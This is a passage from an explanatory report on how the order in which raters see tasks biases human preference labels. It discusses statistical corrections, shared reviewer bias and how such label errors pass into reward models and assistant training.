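A useful check is to rerun the regression with the next task in place of the previous one. The next task can't have influenced a label the rater had already given, so if its coefficient is just as large, the cause is probably something else, such as a manager who sends each rater similar tasks in blocks.

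Even a good audit needs a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 53% after hostile outputs, an auditor needs about 2,200 labels that follow a hostile output, even with unlimited labels that follow neutral ones. If 2% of tasks contain a hostile output, the dataset needs about 110,000 labels. The real number would be higher, because most pairs are not tied and many do not differ in bluntness.

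In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a model of this kind to study which features of an AI-written data analysis made it win. They collected 2,038 votes on 12 language models from 779 users of a website where people submit a dataset and compare two analyses of it. The website assigned sides at random, but the researchers still included a term for any remaining preference for the first position. After adjusting for the language models and other features, they found that a one-standard-deviation advantage in the number of figures multiplied the odds of winning by 1.68. They left the position term out of their leaderboard and relied on the random assignment of sides instead.

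An auditor could add a context term to the same regression, but users cast fewer than three votes each on average, so the data would contain few previous tasks to study.

A developer who trains a reward model with the extra terms should drop them afterwards and score new responses with *r* alone, because the terms are meant to keep the influence of the side and the preceding task out of *r*.

### A correction for scores given in sequence

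Some preference datasets contain scores for single responses instead of choices between two. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) proposes a correction for scores that people give one after another, and tests it with circles of different sizes.

In the first experiment, 240 online workers each saw five circles, one at a time, with two workers assigned to each of the 120 possible orders. For each circle, the worker estimated where its size ranked among all five, choosing one of ten bands from the bottom 10% to the top 10%. Workers could not change earlier answers, and accurate answers earned more money. The average scores for the five circles were closest together when the circles came first and further apart when they came later. The two smallest circles scored lower in later positions, and the largest scored somewhat higher. The workers apparently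 avoided extreme scores until they had seen more of the range.

In a second experiment, fifty workers rated sequences of ten circles that ended with the same five large ones. Workers who had started with five small circles gave the large ones an average of 8.99 out of 10, while those who had started with the large circles gave them 6.78. This contrast effect is much larger than the shifts found in most annotation studies, but the instructions asked workers to judge each circle relative to the others.

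Wang and Pananjady's model assumes that a person compares each item with everything seen so far. Write *t* for the item's position in the sequence, *r*ₜ for its rank among the first *t* items (1 is the lowest) and *y*ₜ for its score. Then

$$y_t = \frac{r_t}{t+1} + \text{error}$$

The first item always has rank 1, so apart from error it gets ½, however good it is. The second gets ⅓ if it is worse than the first and ⅔ if it is better. If every order is equally likely, this rule estimates where an item will rank in the full set with the smallest average squared error.

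Even someone who follows this rule perfectly can put two items in the wrong order. Suppose the circles, numbered from 1 (smallest) to 5 (largest), appear in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2.

| Circle | Rank so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.33 |

Of the 50 workers who saw the circles in this order, 40 scored circle 2 lower than circle 1, although circle 2 is larger. Sixteen of those 40 correctly remembered at the end which circle was larger, so poor memory doesn't fully explain the mistake.

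The correction algorithm takes each item in turn, finds the rank whose predicted score is closest to the item's actual score, and inserts the item at that rank in a growing list. In the example, the last circle's score of 0.33 matches the score predicted for rank 2 out of 5, so the algorithm puts it just above circle 1 and recovers the true order.

Raters usually have some idea of the range before they start, so Wang and Pananjady added a setting for prior experience. It treats the rater as having already seen some number of items, and a larger number means a smaller correction. They suggest estimating this number from items whose true order is known, or choosing it so that two raters who saw the same sequence get similar rankings.

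In the experiment with all 120 orders, the uncorrected scores already ranked the circles well, and the algorithm overcorrected them, especially when it treated workers as having little prior experience. In the second experiment, the algorithm improved the ranking when it treated workers as having already seen five or ten circles, but did badly when it treated them as having no experience. It also helped in the experiment with the misleading order. The correction therefore seems most useful when a particular order is likely to mislead people, and may do harm when the order is random and the effect is small.

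Its assumptions also fit preference data poorly. It assumes a single true ranking of everything in the sequence, but a rater's queue may contain a poem, an answer to a tax question and a piece of code. It doesn't account for anchoring on the rater's own earlier scores. It also allows only for contrast. In the machine-translation data that Mathur and colleagues analysed, scores moved towards the previous score, so this correction would probably make them less accurate. Wang and Pananjady recommend using their ranking alongside the raw scores to identify cases to recheck.

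### Checking doubtful labels again

The usual way to check a label is to ask more people whether it is right. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *JABER* that this can fail when the reviewers share a bias. Their example is a preference label that favours the longer response, or the one shown first. If several reviewers see the same arrangement, they may all approve the label because of the same bias.

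Suppose reviewers normally approve correct labels 73% of the time and incorrect ones 27% of the time, but a shared bias raises approval of one incorrect label to 73%. If seven of ten reviewers approve it, someone who treats the reviews as independent and starts with even odds will conclude that the label is about 98% likely to be correct. More reviews with the same bias will increase that confidence.

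Yang and colleagues instead track two explanations for the approvals. Either the label is correct, or it is wrong and the reviewers are biased. If the label has a 50% chance of being correct and the reviewers have a 30% chance of being biased, confidence in the label settles at 70%, however many similar reviews follow. Only a different kind of evidence can separate the two explanations. For order effects, this could be a new label from someone who sees the two responses with their sides swapped and has just done a different task.

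In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, their method reduced the combined cost of checks and errors by an average of 4.65% compared with a method that tracked the label's correctness and the bias separately. The simulated data came from the same mathematical model that the method uses, with known parameters, whereas a real developer would have to estimate how strong the bias is. The case for varying the conditions of a second check is therefore stronger than the case for this algorithm.

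### How an error reaches the reward model

When each rater sees tasks in a separate random order, carryover mostly acts as noise and has a tiny effect on the estimated scores. Suppose *A* leads *B* by 0.4, and the preceding task raises that lead by 0.12 half the time and lowers it by 0.12 the other half. The standard Bradley–Terry model would then estimate a lead of 0.399.

The result is different if the order depends on the topic or on the model that wrote the responses. Suppose raters usually see requests for emotional support straight after a batch of hostile outputs, and the hostile outputs make blunt answers look better. The reward model can recognise these requests from their text, so it can learn to score blunt answers to them higher. If a hostile output came first every time, a blunt answer that would otherwise win 50% of comparisons would win 53%. If hostile outputs came first 60%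 of the time and warm ones 40%, it would win 50.6%.

If all raters see the tasks in the same order, as they did in the machine-translation data, averaging their labels doesn't remove the preceding task's effect on a given pair. These effects can still cancel out across thousands of pairs if the order is random, but a test set of a few hundred pairs may be too small for them to do so.

Randomizing the order also doesn't remove an effect that is stronger in one direction. In several of the film experiments, negative contexts changed ratings of neutral faces more than positive contexts did, and the same could be true of bland responses. Suppose a bland response's score drops by 0.2 after a bad output and rises by only 0.1 after a good one, while the score of the more distinctive response it is compared with doesn't change. If good and bad outputs are equally common and the two responses are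 equally good, the bland one will win about 48.8% of comparisons instead of 50%. A reward model trained on these comparisons would score bland responses about 0.05 too low, even though every rater had a separate random queue.

Developers could easily miss such an error because they usually test a reward model by checking whether it predicts labels held out from training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if those labels come from the same raters under the same conditions, they contain the same bias, and a model that has learned the bias will look accurate. A better test would use labels from people who worked under different conditions.

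Training the assistant can then magnify the error. Developers usually reward high scores but penalise the assistant for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Write λ for the strength of that penalty and Δ*r* for the error in the difference between two responses' scores. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, the error multiplies the odds of producing one response instead of the other by

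$$e^{\Delta r / \lambda}$$

With Δ*r* = 0.12 and λ = 1, the odds rise by about 13%. With λ = 0.1, they more than triple, so two responses that should have been equally likely would appear 77% and 23% of the time. But a weak penalty also magnifies real differences in quality. At λ = 0.1, a real advantage of 0.4 would multiply the odds by about 55, so the error would matter most between responses that were otherwise about equally good.

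Some influence from earlier outputs may even help. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied how people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affect their preferences. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who wrongly expects perfect driving may favor it and help train a car that drives off the cliff. In their human study, priming changed participants' beliefs about an agent and significantly changed their preferences.

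This is some of the best evidence that material shown beforehand can change preference labels, although they concerned an agent's actions rather than chatbot responses. In simulations, training usually worked best when the labeller's beliefs were close to the ideal ones, and assuming that the agent would act optimally was often a mistake. A rater who has just watched the agent drive badly may therefore give more useful labels than one who hasn't. An auditor who removed every effect of earlier outputs would lose this information.

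### Evidence from trained classifiers

The clearest evidence that a change in the rating task can affect a trained model comes from hate-speech labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, 917 people labelled 3,000 tweets using five screen layouts, with three people labelling each tweet in each layout. Depending on the layout, 26.8% to 33.5% of the labels were "hate speech" and 51.6% to 59.0% were "offensive language".

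The researchers then used the labels from each layout to train classifiers based on BERT, a small language model. They used 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing. The classifiers for offensive language scored between 77.2% and 80.2% on a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive tweets. The lowest score came from the layout that put every question on one screen, which the researchers suspect is the most common in practice.

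The classifiers also disagreed about individual tweets. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between classifiers trained on different layouts ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech. Some of this disagreement would probably have arisen even with a single layout, because different people supplied each set of labels. Classifiers did no better on test labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from other layouts, although one might have expected them to if they had learned each layout's peculiarities.

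The experiment changed the layout and the order of questions, but not the preceding tweet. It supports the general claim that collection methods can affect a trained model, but it doesn't show that carryover does.

### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose one way raters' working conditions could affect a chatbot. They suspect that raters under prolonged stress come to prefer replies that comfort the user immediately, validate the user's feelings unconditionally, and are slow to suggest outside help or a solution. An assistant trained on these raters' labels would write more such replies, mainly to people who are distressed or lonely.

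Their paper, from September 2026, contains a hypothesis and an audit plan but no data. An auditor would give models 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and situations on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. The auditor would collect at least five responses to each prompt and measure, for example, the ratio of sentences that validate the user's feelings to sentences that offer a solution. The hypothesis predicts a marked difference between responses to distressing and neutral prompts. If the developer had simply trained the model to be warm, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would expect a similar rise in warmth across all prompts.

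That comparison is weak evidence about raters, because a developer might deliberately train a model to be especially comforting to people in distress. The proposed pilot can't settle the matter either, because it compares three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model whose newly generated preference comparisons were rated by GPT-4o, not by people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the pilot only as a test of their measurements.

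Labels would test the hypothesis more directly. If it is right, the same rater should favour comforting replies more after hours of distressing material than before it, even when the prompts are similar. If labels stay stable once the auditor accounts for topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis becomes less plausible. Companies that hold rater codes and task histories could run this test now.

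### Whether a large dataset averages the errors out

In a large preference dataset, small label errors from ordinary carryover probably cancel out. The remaining error should be tiny if the order is random for each rater, the effect is about equally strong in both directions, and the developer cares about average scores. Noise can narrow the gaps between a reward model's scores, as the experiments with reversed labels showed. But a shift of 0.12 would change only about 3% of labels on tied pairs and fewer on others, so this narrowing should also be small.

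A larger dataset can't remove an error that favours one kind of response. If blunt answers win 53% of comparisons that should be tied, a developer can estimate that rate to within about 1 percentage point with 10,000 labels and to within 0.1 with a million, but the estimate will still be close to 53% instead of the correct 50%.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply to the objection with evidence that inconsistent raters can give systematically different ratings from consistent ones. In a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher out of 100 than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The scale may partly explain the difference, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The result also doesn't show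 that order caused the inconsistency. But it is a good reason not to delete inconsistent raters routinely, because that can change the average judgment as well as reduce the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.
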